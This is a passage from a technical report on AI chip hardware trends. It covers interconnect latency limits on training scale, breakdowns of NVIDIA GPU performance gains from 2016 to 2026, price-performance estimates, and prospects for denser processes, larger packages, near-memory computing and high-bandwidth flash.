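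Links between pods are much slower. A TPU v5p can send 90 gigabytes per second to each neighbor but only about 6 to other pods. This is usually enough because developers use data parallelism between pods, which exchange gradients once per step. Each pod needs only about 71,000 tokens per step for its computation to take as long as the exchange. Google has since increased this bandwidth up to fourfold for the TPU 8t, according to Google Cloud. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* says speedups will be nearly proportional for up to a million chips.

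### Distance, power and delay

A copper wire loses more of a signal at higher frequencies, so faster signaling shortens the distance the signal can travel. Engineers measure the loss in decibels, which add up along the wire. At a loss of 22 decibels, less than 1% of the signal's power arrives. If faster signaling doubles the loss per meter, the wire can be only half as long for the same total loss. Copper can reach across a rack but not across a data center, which is one reason NVIDIA packs its GPUs so tightly.

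Optical fiber carries signals much farther than copper but has needed more power. NVIDIA's *What Is NVLink?* gives a figure of 1.3 picojoules per bit for fourth-generation NVLink, which uses copper. A conventional optical module draws 30 watts to send 1.6 terabits per second, or about 19 picojoules per bit.

More bandwidth also does little for short messages, because part of the time doesn't depend on their length:

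time = delay + bytes ÷ bandwidth

An exchange among eight GPUs has a delay of about 10 microseconds. Receiving a megabyte at 900 gigabytes per second adds 1.1 microseconds, for a total of 11.1. Doubling the bandwidth lowers the total to 10.6, a gain of only 5%. At 10 microseconds each, DeepSeek R1's 120 exchanges would add 1.2 milliseconds to every pass through the model, however fast the links were. Epoch AI identifies network delay as a critical bottleneck to generating text quickly. It also found that delay has improved less since 2017 than any other hardware measure relevant to training.

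### How large a training run the links allow

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated how data movement would limit a three-month training run. A larger model needs more training tokens and more computation per token, so the number of GPUs has to grow faster than the model. Each GPU then gets a smaller piece of every multiplication, until moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. For H100s in servers of eight, they estimated that utilization starts to fall substantially at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which corresponds to a model with around 15 trillion weights. The threshold for A100s was slightly higher, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because arithmetic speed increased more than bandwidth from the A100 to the H100.

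Beyond that point, developers can still train larger models by accepting lower utilization. But delay sets a limit that no number of GPUs can overcome. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, with two multiplications per layer in each, and every multiplication takes at least about 9 microseconds, including communication. With 120 layers and batches of 4 million tokens:

```
time per step:   4 × 120 × 9 microseconds      =  4.3 milliseconds
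steps:           90 days ÷ 4.3 milliseconds    =  1.8 billion
tokens:          1.8 billion × 4 million       =  7.2 × 10^15
weights:         tokens ÷ 20                   =  3.6 × 10^14
compute:         6 × weights × tokens          =  1.6 × 10^31 FLOP
```

The published estimate of the "latency wall" is 2 × 10^31 FLOP. It could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or more, because the limit in the formula rises fourfold with each doubling of the batch size, doubling of the training time or halving of the delay.

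Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also tested how better hardware would move the point at which utilization falls:

| Hardware | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100 servers | 2 × 10^28 |
| One-tenth of the delay | 1 × 10^29 |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both | 5 × 10^31 |
| One-tenth of the delay and unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10^31 |

Extending NVLink to every GPU would raise the threshold by a factor of 20, and reducing the delay as well would raise it by a factor of 2,500. Racks of 72 GPUs are a step toward the third row, but a run this large would need many racks, with slower links between them.

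The most uncertain assumption is how large batches can get. Beyond a "critical batch size", adding tokens to a batch makes the gradient more accurate but hardly reduces the number of training steps needed. For its main estimate, Epoch AI assumed this size grows with the cube root of the number of weights, so a model eight times as large can use batches twice as large. It also tried a newer formula from Zhang and colleagues (2024), in which the critical batch size is 17.75 × D^0.47 for D training tokens. This moved the drop in utilization to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, and an even more optimistic formula from DeepSeek moved it to 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

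These formulas need to hold far beyond the runs used to test them. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) applied Zhang and colleagues' formula to runs of up to 152 billion tokens. A run at the original threshold would use about 300 trillion tokens, and the formula would give it a batch of about 110 million tokens. DeepSeek-V2 used a batch of about 40 million.

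Optimizers turn gradients into changes to the weights, and better ones could allow larger batches. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), an optimizer called Muon needed fewer tokens than the usual Adam type to reach the same loss, and its relative advantage didn't shrink as batches grew. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon reached a lower loss with larger batches than AdamW, a variant of Adam, did with smaller ones. The batches started small and grew early in training. Neither result shows how far the critical batch size would rise at 10^28 FLOP, but both suggest that the main estimate is cautious. *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) still cites the original thresholds.

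Real clusters can have problems much earlier than the model predicts, because it assumes that GPUs never fail and the network runs at a constant speed. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) reports that training jobs often stop speeding up once they use more than a small number of servers. The causes include uneven traffic and poor overlap between communication and arithmetic, so buying more peak bandwidth doesn't always help.

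The largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The first threshold is 40 times higher, and training runs would reach it in a little over two years if they kept growing at the recent rate of five times a year. The latency wall is less urgent because cost would probably limit training runs first. At 2024 rental prices for H100s, even a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

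### Optical links in the chip package

In a conventional optical connection, a switch chip sends an electrical signal across a circuit board to a removable module at the edge of the box. The signal weakens on the way, so a processor in the module restores it before the module converts it to light. With co-packaged optics, the converter sits beside the switch chip in the same package. NVIDIA reports that this reduces the electrical loss from 22 decibels to about 4, so about 40% of the signal's power arrives instead of less than 1%. The link no longer needs a processor to restore the signal, and lasers outside the package can each supply several converters.

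According to NAND Research's *NVIDIA Optics Supply Chain*, the power for a port of 1.6 terabits per second falls by 70%, from 30 watts to 9, or from about 19 picojoules per bit to 5.6. SemiAnalysis puts the saving at more than 50%, with 80% as a common goal.

The effect on a whole data center is smaller. If each GPU has a 1.6-terabit connection to a network with two layers of switches, it needs about three switch ports, and co-packaged optics would save 63 watts per GPU, or 2.5% of the 2,500 watts per GPU in NVIDIA's site plan. Reliability may matter more. NVIDIA advertises that the network will run ten times as long between incidents, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production* argues that most operators will care more about this than power.

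Operators began using the technology at scale in 2026. According to *Spectrum-X Photonics*, the cloud company Lambda put NVIDIA's InfiniBand version into production in June, and NVIDIA calls it the first large deployment. The Ethernet version is in full production, and CoreWeave, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are also among the first customers. These switches connect racks to one another, but the NVLink connections inside Vera Rubin racks still use copper.

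Using light for NVLink would let the fast group extend beyond one rack, but it would take more power. Rubin carries 1.8 terabytes per second in each direction, which would require nine 1.6-terabit ports at each end. Together, these ports would draw about 160 watts per GPU with co-packaged optics or 540 with conventional modules, compared with about 37 for copper, based on the figure for fourth-generation NVLink. Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026) reports that NVIDIA plans to use the same optical hardware in its NVLink switches as in its other networks. Amazon may also use optical links within its fast groups. SemiAnalysis expects these links to provide most of the billion dollars in annual revenue that the supplier Celestial AI forecasts for the end of 2028.

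## How much each source contributed

Number formats, matrix units, memory and links all improved during the same years, so their effects have to be separated. This section starts with NVIDIA's data-center GPUs because the company has published similar specifications for every generation. The highest dense rate in those specifications rose from 21.2 teraFLOP/s for the P100 in 2016 to 35,000 teraFLOP/s for Rubin in 2026, a factor of about 1,650.

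### NVIDIA's data-center GPUs from 2016 to 2026

All speeds in this table are dense rates in teraFLOP/s:

| GPU | FP32 | 16-bit | 8-bit | FP4 | Transistors (billions) | Power (watts) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100, 2016 | 10.6 | 21.2 | | | 15.3 | 300 | 0.73 |
| V100, 2017 | 15.7 | 125 | | | 21.1 | 300 | 0.9 |
| A100, 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | 624 | | 54.2 | 400 | 2.0 |
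| H100, 2022 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | | 80 | 700 | 3.35 |
| B200, 2024 | 80 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 208 | 1,000 | 8.0 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 2025 | 80 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 208 | 1,400 | 8.0 |
| Rubin, 2026 | 130 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 336 | 1,800–2,300 | 19.2 |

The FP32 rates are for the GPUs' ordinary arithmetic circuits. The other rates are for matrix units, except on the P100, which had none. The A100's 8-bit rate is for integers. Rubin's power is the least certain figure. NVIDIA's data sheet doesn't list it, and AgentWiki, an online reference site, gives about 1,800 watts for one operating mode and 2,300 for another.

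In ten years, the number of transistors rose 22-fold and 16-bit speed rose 189-fold, but FP32 speed rose only 12-fold. FP32 speed per transistor fell by more than 40% because NVIDIA used most of the new transistors for other things.

The whole gain splits into four factors:

```
second die in the package                      2
more transistors on each die                  11
more 16-bit speed per transistor             8.6
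Rubin's FP4 rate ÷ its 16-bit rate          8.75

2 × 11 × 8.6 × 8.75  =  about 1,650
```

### Sixteen-bit speed per transistor

Dividing a chip's 16-bit throughput by its transistor count gives a rough measure of how well NVIDIA used its transistors for matrix arithmetic. It excludes gains from shorter number formats and from adding transistors, but it still includes gains from faster clocks.

| GPU | 16-bit teraFLOP/s per billion transistors | 16-bit teraFLOP/s per watt |
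|---|---|---|
| P100 | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| V100 | 5.9 | 0.42 |
| A100 | 5.8 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 12.0 | 1.8 |
| Rubin, at 2,300 watts | 11.9 | 1.7 |

The step from the P100 to the V100 most clearly shows how much matrix units added. NVIDIA released the two GPUs a year apart, with the same power limit and a similar manufacturing process, and speed per transistor rose by a factor of 4.3. Within the V100, the matrix units are four times as fast as the ordinary circuits in 16-bit arithmetic, which is nearly the same gain.

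Speed per transistor then stayed flat from the V100 to the A100. NVIDIA doubled the matrix arithmetic in each processor block, but it also used transistors for features that a dense 16-bit rate doesn't measure, such as sparsity, 8-bit matrix arithmetic and a cache of 40 megabytes instead of 6.

The H100 brought the second jump:

```
matrix arithmetic per block per tick      × 2
processor blocks (108 to 132)             × 1.22
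clock speed (1.41 to 1.83 gigahertz)      × 1.30
16-bit speed                              × 3.17
transistors                               × 1.48
16-bit speed per transistor               × 2.1
```

Without the faster clock, speed per transistor would have risen by a factor of about 1.65. The power limit also rose by 75%, so this jump didn't come from design alone.

Since 2022, 16-bit speed per transistor has stayed between 10.8 and 12.4. Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and has 4.2 times as many transistors, so the extra transistors account for the whole gain. But in FP8, Rubin's speed per transistor is about twice the H100's. The 16-bit figure may therefore have stayed flat because NVIDIA focused on lower precision, rather than because designers had reached a limit.

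### Gains from more silicon and more power

Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100. Half of this gain comes from a second die, which doubles the silicon in each GPU, and half comes from higher density. Each of Rubin's two dies has about 2.1 times as many transistors as the H100's single die, which is growth of about 20% a year.

The B200 relied even more on its second die. It is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but each die is only 14% faster than an H100.

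Blackwell Ultra has as many transistors as the B200 and uses 40% more power. Its 16-bit speed is only 11% higher, so speed per watt fell by 21%. Efficiency improved only in FP4, the format NVIDIA expected customers to use, where speed rose by 67% and speed per watt by 19%.

If Rubin draws 2,300 watts at full speed, it does only 23% more 16-bit arithmetic per watt than the H100 did four years earlier. Some of that power goes to memory with 5.7 times the bandwidth, so the efficiency of the arithmetic circuits may have improved by more than 23%. The V100 did six times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the P100 had a year earlier, without using more power.

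### Dally's breakdown of a thousandfold gain

The best-known breakdown covers an earlier period. In his 2023 slides, Dally plotted the peak speed of NVIDIA's GPUs for running models. The last column of this table lists the main change at each step:

| GPU | Trillion operations per second | Gain over the previous row | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X, 2012 | 3.94 | | |
| M40, 2015 | 6.84 | 1.7× | More FP32 circuits |
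| P100, 2016 | 21.2 | 3.1× | 16-bit numbers and a new process |
| V100, 2017 | 125 | 5.9× | Matrix units |
| Quadro RTX 8000, 2018 | 261 | 2.1× | 8-bit integers |
| A100, 2020 | 1,248 | 4.8× | Sparsity and a new process |
| H100, 2022 | 4,000 | 3.2× | Larger matrix units and a new process |

Dally attributed a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to complex instructions (including the matrix instructions), 2.5 to the manufacturing process and 2 to sparsity:

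16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,000

The product agrees with the measured ratio, 4,000 ÷ 3.94 = 1,015. A thousandfold gain in ten years means speed doubled every year. According to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, the magazine IEEE Spectrum was the first to call this trend "Huang's Law", after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

The total is correct for peak speeds, but the split between the factors depends on how the gain from lower precision is measured. Dally counts each halving of the number of bits as a factor of 4, based on the saving in multiplication energy, but each halving only doubles the H100's published speed. Measured by published speed, going from 32 to 8 bits contributes a factor of 4 rather than 16, so the remaining factor of 4 has to come from other sources.

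Power also rose, from 235 watts for the K20X to 700 for the H100, so speed per watt improved about 340-fold. If all of Dally's factors were savings in energy per operation, their product would be 340 rather than 1,000. The breakdown has no term for the tripling of power, so one or more of the other factors must be too large.

Several other features make the gain look bigger than most users would have noticed:

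- The rates for the A100 and H100 assume sparsity, which few operators use. Without it, the gain is about 500-fold.
- NVIDIA built the K20X for graphics and scientific computing, so the starting point was a chip poorly suited to neural networks.
- Memory bandwidth rose only 13-fold, from 0.25 to 3.35 terabytes per second. With weights a quarter as long, the H100 can generate text for a single user at most 54 times as fast as the K20X.

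The breakdown leaves out speedups from software. In benchmark results that Dally showed in the same talk, new software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast at training within two and a half years.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Dally's lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* extended the comparison to Blackwell and put the gain at 5,000 times in 12 years. He gave a factor for every source except complex instructions, which account for the rest, or about 13:

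| Source | Up to the H100 | Up to Blackwell | Added by Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 | 2 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 13 | 1.04 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Second die | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |

Halving numerical precision and doubling the silicon accounted for a factor of four in Blackwell's fivefold gain. Matrix instructions had earlier provided more than a tenfold gain, but they added almost nothing in Blackwell. The 4% is approximate because the individual factors are rounded, but it agrees with Dally's estimate that instruction overhead is already down to about 11%.

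Dally's figures for number formats aren't entirely consistent. He said that the steps to 16 and 8 bits each gained a factor of four and the step to 4 bits "almost 4x". Those gains multiply to nearly 64, but he put the total at 32. That total fits only if the last step gained a factor of two, which is the ratio of the B200's FP4 rate to its FP8 rate.

Dally also explained why he credited the manufacturing process with only a threefold gain. He used performance per watt rather than the process names, which went from 28 to 4 nanometers, a factor of seven. He noted that the names "are a little bit made up" and that the spacing of the metal wires shrank slightly less than threefold.

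### Epoch AI's hardware trends

Dally's breakdown compares a few NVIDIA flagships. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI fitted trends to 47 accelerators released from 2010 to 2023, including some from AMD and Google, and checked them against 1,948 other GPUs. These growth rates follow from its doubling times:

| Measure | Accelerators with data | Doubling time (years) | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 speed | 45 | 2.3 | 35% |
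| FP32 speed per dollar | 33 | 2.1 | 39% |
| FP32 speed per watt | 43 | 3.0 | 26% |
| Number of transistors | 42 | 2.9 | 27% |
| Memory capacity | 47 | 4 | 19% |
| Memory bandwidth | 47 | 4 | 19% |

FP32 speed grew 35% a year, only a little faster than the number of transistors, which grew 27% a year. Over ten years, those rates give factors of 20 and 11, leaving less than a factor of two for everything else. That remainder is uncertain because the margins of error for the two trends overlap slightly. Clock speeds showed no significant trend. Progress at a fixed 32-bit precision and without matrix units therefore came mostly from adding transistors.

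There were too few chips with matrix units to fit a trend for shorter formats, so the study compared each chip's rates with its own FP32 rate. On average, matrix units were about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, 13 times with 8-bit integers and 18 times with 4-bit integers. The H100 was 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers and 30 times with 8-bit integers. At the historical rate, FP32 speed would take about 11 years to rise 30-fold. According to the study, shorter numbers don't explain all of the H100's advantage, because NVIDIA had optimized the chip for those formats.

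Epoch AI has since expanded its hardware database to more than 180 accelerators, and the estimates have varied. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found growth of 36% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and a similar rate in 32-bit arithmetic, with further gains from matrix units and shorter formats. But when Epoch AI introduced the database, it put the growth in raw operations per second at only about 20% a year. Over a decade, 36% annual growth multiplies performance by 22, while 20% multiplies it by 6. The choice of chips and starting dates probably explains the difference. The FP32 performance of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs grew by about 28% a year from the P100 to Rubin.

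Growth in energy efficiency also depends on whether matrix units are counted. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, measured the leading chips in 16-bit arithmetic with matrix units and found growth of 40% a year, compared with 26% for FP32. The most efficient chips were Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 teraFLOP/s per watt, and the H100, at 1.4. If the 40% trend had continued for four years from the H100, Rubin would do 5.4 teraFLOP/s per watt in 16-bit arithmetic, but it does at most 2.2, even at the lower of its two power figures.

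### Speed per dollar

Epoch AI estimated price-performance from the sales and prices of 24 chips over the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025. The performance an average dollar bought rose 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The figure was still current in the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

The measure multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the format. The H100 scores about 15,800 in both 16-bit (989 × 16) and 8-bit (1,979 × 8) arithmetic. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, which leaves the score unchanged, so the 49% comes mostly from other sources. Blackwell Ultra is an exception because its FP4 circuits are unusually fast. It scores 40,000 in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic and 60,000 in FP4.

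Blackwell Ultra also shows how much the measure matters over a longer period. Epoch AI estimates that it costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation:

| Measure of speed | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 118× | 21× |
| Speed × bits (Epoch AI's estimate) | about 200× | 37× |
| Speed in the shortest format | 708× | 129× |

The prices are estimates because most buyers negotiate privately. Epoch AI prices the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Its scores imply prices of about $37,000 for the Blackwell GPU in a GB200 system and $42,000 for Blackwell Ultra. If those prices are right, 16-bit speed per dollar rose by only about 55% from the H100 to Blackwell Ultra.

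Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The data cover only one change of NVIDIA generation, so the 49% depends heavily on the size and timing of that change.

The average can also rise when buyers change suppliers. Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times the H100's performance per dollar, so a shift in spending toward TPUs would raise the average even if no chip improved. Part of this gap comes from profit margins, because Epoch AI prices TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of an H100 includes NVIDIA's profit.

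### Fuchs and Wentzlaff's accelerator wall

To separate design from transistors, Fuchs and Wentzlaff first estimated what each chip's transistors could do regardless of design. They built a model from the data sheets of 1,612 processors and 1,001 GPUs, which takes a chip's manufacturing process, area, clock speed and power limit. When a company hadn't published the number of transistors, they estimated it from the area in square millimeters and the process in nanometers:

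transistors = 4.99 billion × (area ÷ process²)^0.877

Dividing a chip's measured gain by this physical gain leaves the gain from design, which they call the chip specialization return.

| Application | Gain in speed | Specialization return |
|---|---|---|
| Video decoding chips | up to 64× | below 1 for the fastest chips |
| Graphics on GPUs, five tests in three games | 4–6× | 0.95–1.44 |
| Image recognition with AlexNet | about 24× | up to 6 |
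| Image recognition with VGG-16 | about 9× | up to 6 |

AlexNet and VGG-16 are early neural networks that researchers ran on FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can rewire. These had the highest returns of the four, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected those returns to level off as the field matured.

The forecast assumed that transistors would stop improving at 5 nanometers. It extended the trend for the best chips to that point in two ways, with gains either proportional to physical capability or growing only with its logarithm. The two curves gave a further speedup of 2.1 to 3.4 times for neural networks on FPGAs and 3 to 130 times for video decoding, where the result depended more on the choice of curve than on the data.

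Seven years later, the forecast has a mixed record. The formula gives about 106 billion transistors for a chip of the H100's size on a 5-nanometer process, reasonably close to the actual 80 billion. But manufacturing continued past 5 nanometers, and Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC makes Rubin on a 3-nanometer process. NVIDIA also exceeded the size of a single die by joining two in one package.

The speed forecast is harder to test because it covered FPGAs with a 150-watt power limit, not GPUs with matrix units. A rough version of the method, using only transistor counts, gives two very different answers for the V100 and Rubin:

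```
16-bit speed:              32  =  16 × 2
speed in shortest format:  280  =  16 × 17.6
```

The 16 is the growth in transistor count, and the last number in each line is the return from design. In 16-bit arithmetic, the return doubled with the H100 and then stopped growing, much as Fuchs and Wentzlaff predicted for a mature field. Designers got around the limit by changing the computation from multiplying 16-bit numbers to multiplying 4-bit numbers.

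### Why the breakdowns disagree

The three approaches can disagree widely even about the same two chips. This table splits the thousandfold gain from the K20X to the H100 in three ways:

| What counts as general hardware progress | General progress | Shorter numbers and matrix units | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of the manufacturing process (Dally) | 2.5 | 200 | 2 |
| Number of transistors (based on Fuchs and Wentzlaff) | 11 | 45 | 2 |
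| FP32 speed (based on Epoch AI) | 17 | 30 | 2 |

The H100 has 11 times as many transistors as the K20X, which had 7.1 billion. It is 17 times as fast in FP32, and its dense 8-bit rate is 30 times its own FP32 rate. The factors in each row multiply to about 1,000.

The estimates differ mainly in how much of the gain they attribute to the manufacturing process. When wires are three times as close together in both directions, up to nine times as many circuits fit in the same area. But the energy each circuit uses doesn't fall by a factor of nine, so a chip with a fixed power limit can't run them all at full speed. Dally's factor of 2.5 therefore suits a data center that can't get more electricity, while transistor counts are more useful to a buyer who can get more power but pays for every chip. FP32 speed is the easiest of the three measures to check, but it depends on how much of each chip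 NVIDIA used for FP32 circuits.

A thousandfold gain is ten doublings. Shorter numbers and matrix units account for about five to eight of them, depending on the method, and sparsity accounts for one more. General progress accounts for the remaining one to four, so most of the growth in peak speed over that decade came from one-time sources.

From the H100 to Rubin, peak dense speed rose by a factor of 17.7, or about four doublings. Two came from transistors, including one from the second die, and two from shorter formats. Other measures of the same improvement are much smaller:

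| Measure | Gain from the H100 to Rubin |
|---|---|
| Speed in the shortest dense format | 17.7× |
| FP8 speed | 8.8× |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.7× |
| 16-bit speed | 4.0× |
| 16-bit speed per watt, with Rubin at 2,300 watts | 1.2× |
| 16-bit speed per transistor | 0.96× |

Which of these measures is right depends on the workload. A company that trains in FP4 can get much of the 17.7-fold gain, while memory bandwidth limits an operator that generates text for a few users at a time.

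Partly for this reason, Epoch AI introduced a new index in November 2026 that covers memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while capacity in 8-bit FLOP/s grew 2.6-fold (Li 2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Both figures rise with the number of chips sold, so the 1.8-fold difference between them probably comes from newer systems having better memory and faster links for the same 8-bit speed.

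## What could replace the exhausted gains

Two of the four doublings in peak speed between the H100 and Rubin came from using fewer bits per number, and designers can halve the number of bits at most twice more. Matrix units have already removed most of the instruction overhead. Possible replacements for these gains range from manufacturing processes with production dates to devices that work only in laboratories. Most of the published figures for their gains are estimates or come from the companies that sell the technology.

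### Denser transistors

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Rubin on a 3-nanometer process, is moving to 2-nanometer processes (N2) and then to a family named in ångströms (tenths of a nanometer). TSMC (2026) announced two of these, A13 and A12, in April. The A14 figures below come from Converge Digest, and those for A16 and A12 come from ITHome's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), which covers a TSMC forum in November. N2P and N3P are improved versions of N2 and N3.

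| Process | Production | Compared with | Gain, according to TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | around the end of 2026 | N2P | up to 10% faster or 20% less power |
| N2U | 2028 | N2P | 3–4% faster or 8–10% less power |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | up to 15% faster or 30% less power, 20% denser logic |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | 6% less area |
| A12 | 2029 | N3P | 2.3 times the energy efficiency |

A designer can take the full speed gain or the full power saving, but not both. A chip that uses 30% less power at the same speed does 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as much work per joule.

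The A12 figure is the most useful for a forecast because it spans several steps. If a GPU on A12 arrives in 2030, four years after Rubin, a 2.3-fold gain would average 23% a year. That is close to the 26% a year that Epoch AI found for FP32 speed per watt, so smaller transistors could keep improving efficiency at nearly the old rate for a few more years.

Density is growing more slowly. Moving from N2 to A14 and then to A13 fits 1.28 times as much logic into the same area (1.2 ÷ 0.94), while the number of transistors per die more than doubled from the H100 to Rubin. ITHome reports that wafer prices could rise by up to 20% in 2027. A process that is 20% denser and costs 20% more per wafer provides no more transistors per dollar.

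Even this repeatable source includes some one-time gains. A16 moves the wires that supply power to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. NVIDIA plans to use it for Feynman, a later GPU generation. Later processes can improve the wiring on the back, but the gain from moving the power wires there comes only once.

A sudden acceleration is unlikely because each manufacturing process takes years to develop. TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度* (2026) reports that, according to TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, a process takes five to seven years to go from development to large-scale production. A process that TSMC started developing in 2026 would therefore reach large-scale production no earlier than about 2031.

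### Larger packages and whole wafers

Designers can also join more dies in one package. Chipmakers measure package size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area their equipment can print in a single exposure, slightly more than the H100 die's 814 square millimeters. TSMC already produces 5.5-reticle packages and plans to make 14-reticle ones in 2028, with room for about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of HBM. It plans to offer a 40-reticle system built on a whole wafer in 2029.

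Compared with Rubin, the 14-reticle package would have five times as many processor dies but only 2.5 times as many memory stacks. Unless each stack were twice as fast, the package would have less memory bandwidth per FLOP than Rubin. It would also draw around 10 kilowatts if each die and its share of the memory used as much power as in Rubin.

Putting ten dies in a package mainly reduces communication overhead, without making any individual die more efficient. Dies in the same package can exchange data over shorter wires than separate GPUs can. The eight-way splits of a weight matrix that now rely on NVLink could run inside one package.

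Manufacturing becomes riskier as packages grow. Design & Reuse's *TSMC Highlights 2nm and Advanced Packaging Progress* (2026) reports that, according to TSMC, more than 98% of 5.5-reticle packages work. If defects depend only on the number of parts, about 0.98³ = 94% of packages with three times as many parts would work. Each failure would also waste more silicon and memory. Large packages can also bend and crack because their materials expand at different rates as they heat up. In a Reuters report reproduced on SemiWiki, the analyst Ian Cutress says that Rubin had these problems and that TSMC isn't directly addressing how it will solve them.

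Package size also has a hard limit. A standard wafer is 300 millimeters across and has the area of about 80 reticles, so a 40-reticle system could double in size at most once more. After that, designers would have to stack silicon vertically. TSMC plans to offer stacked A14 dies in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as the N2 version. But two stacked processors would have to release their combined heat through the surface of one.

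### Memory on the processor and computing near memory

If memory sat on top of the processor instead of beside it, the connections could cover the whole area between the two and would no longer be limited by the length of the die's edge.

Ma and Patterson describe two versions of this idea. One puts arithmetic circuits in the base die at the bottom of an ordinary HBM stack. Bandwidth stays the same because the memory interface doesn't change, but the shorter path uses a third to a half as much power. If all the data read from Rubin's memory took this path, memory power would fall from about 470 watts to between 160 and 235, saving 10 to 14% of the GPU's total of 2,300 watts. The other uses a new, denser connection between memory and processor, which raises both bandwidth and efficiency but probably requires an industry standard.

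Heat is the main obstacle, and Ma and Patterson suggest reducing it by running the arithmetic circuits at low voltage and clock speed. The slower circuits would still be fast enough for decode, which does little arithmetic on each byte, but not for training or prompt processing, so the technique suits chips that only generate text.

A more extreme approach puts small processors inside the memory dies, next to the banks of cells. Ma and Patterson estimate that this "processing in memory" provides 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, compared with 2 to 5 times for processing near memory, which keeps processor and memory on separate dies. They still prefer separate dies for data centers. Processors in the memory banks need the work split into pieces of only 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact, while a separate processor can handle pieces of 16 to 32 gigabytes. Kimi K3's 1.5 terabytes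 of weights would need about 23,000 pieces of 64 megabytes but only 47 of 32 gigabytes. Logic circuits made with a DRAM process are also slow and power-hungry, and they take up space that could hold memory.

Samsung and SK hynix have built memory with processors inside, and AMD and Marvell have designs that place logic near memory. None of these has replaced ordinary HBM in the leading accelerators. The gains Ma and Patterson give for language models are estimates for a research program, not measurements of a product. Moving the processor next to the memory would also give a one-time gain, although designers could later fit more connections into each square millimeter.

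### High-bandwidth flash

Flash is the memory in phones and solid-state drives. It is much denser than DRAM but slower, and each cell wears out after a limited number of writes. High-bandwidth flash (HBF) stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM dies, so that many of them can deliver data at once. SanDisk proposed it and SK hynix later joined the work. Ma and Patterson compare the two with approximate figures for one stack:

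| | HBF | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (gigabytes) | 512 | 48 |
| Read bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 1,638 | 1,638 |
| Power (watts) | under 80 | 40 |
| Read delay (nanoseconds) | thousands | 10–100 |
| Smallest read (bytes) | 4,096 | 32 |
| Number of writes before wearing out | low | high |

Flash suits a model's weights, which don't change while the model is running. It is a poor fit for the keys and values that attention stores for each user, because the chip writes new ones for every token. A GPU would therefore need both flash and DRAM. With four stacks of each, it would have 2,240 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold all of Kimi K3, which now takes at least six Rubin GPUs.

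However, the model would run slowly on that one GPU. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, or about 55 gigabytes in MXFP4. Four HBF stacks can read 6.6 terabytes per second, so a single user would get at most about 119 tokens per second. If many users shared the GPU, their tokens together would need nearly every expert, and reading all 1.5 terabytes would take 0.23 seconds. Each user would then get about four tokens per second.

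HBF therefore helps most when a model is very large but uses few of its weights at a time, or when the context changes slowly, as with a library of documents or code that many users search. Its tenfold capacity gain is a one-time step, but Ma and Patterson report that flash capacity still doubles every three years (26% a year), while DRAM capacity grows less than 15% a year.

In late 2026, high-bandwidth flash (HBF) was still mainly a research topic. *FlashAccel* (2026), *FLINT* (2026) and *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving* (2026) all study how accelerators could use it to run language models.

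### Weights in on-chip memory

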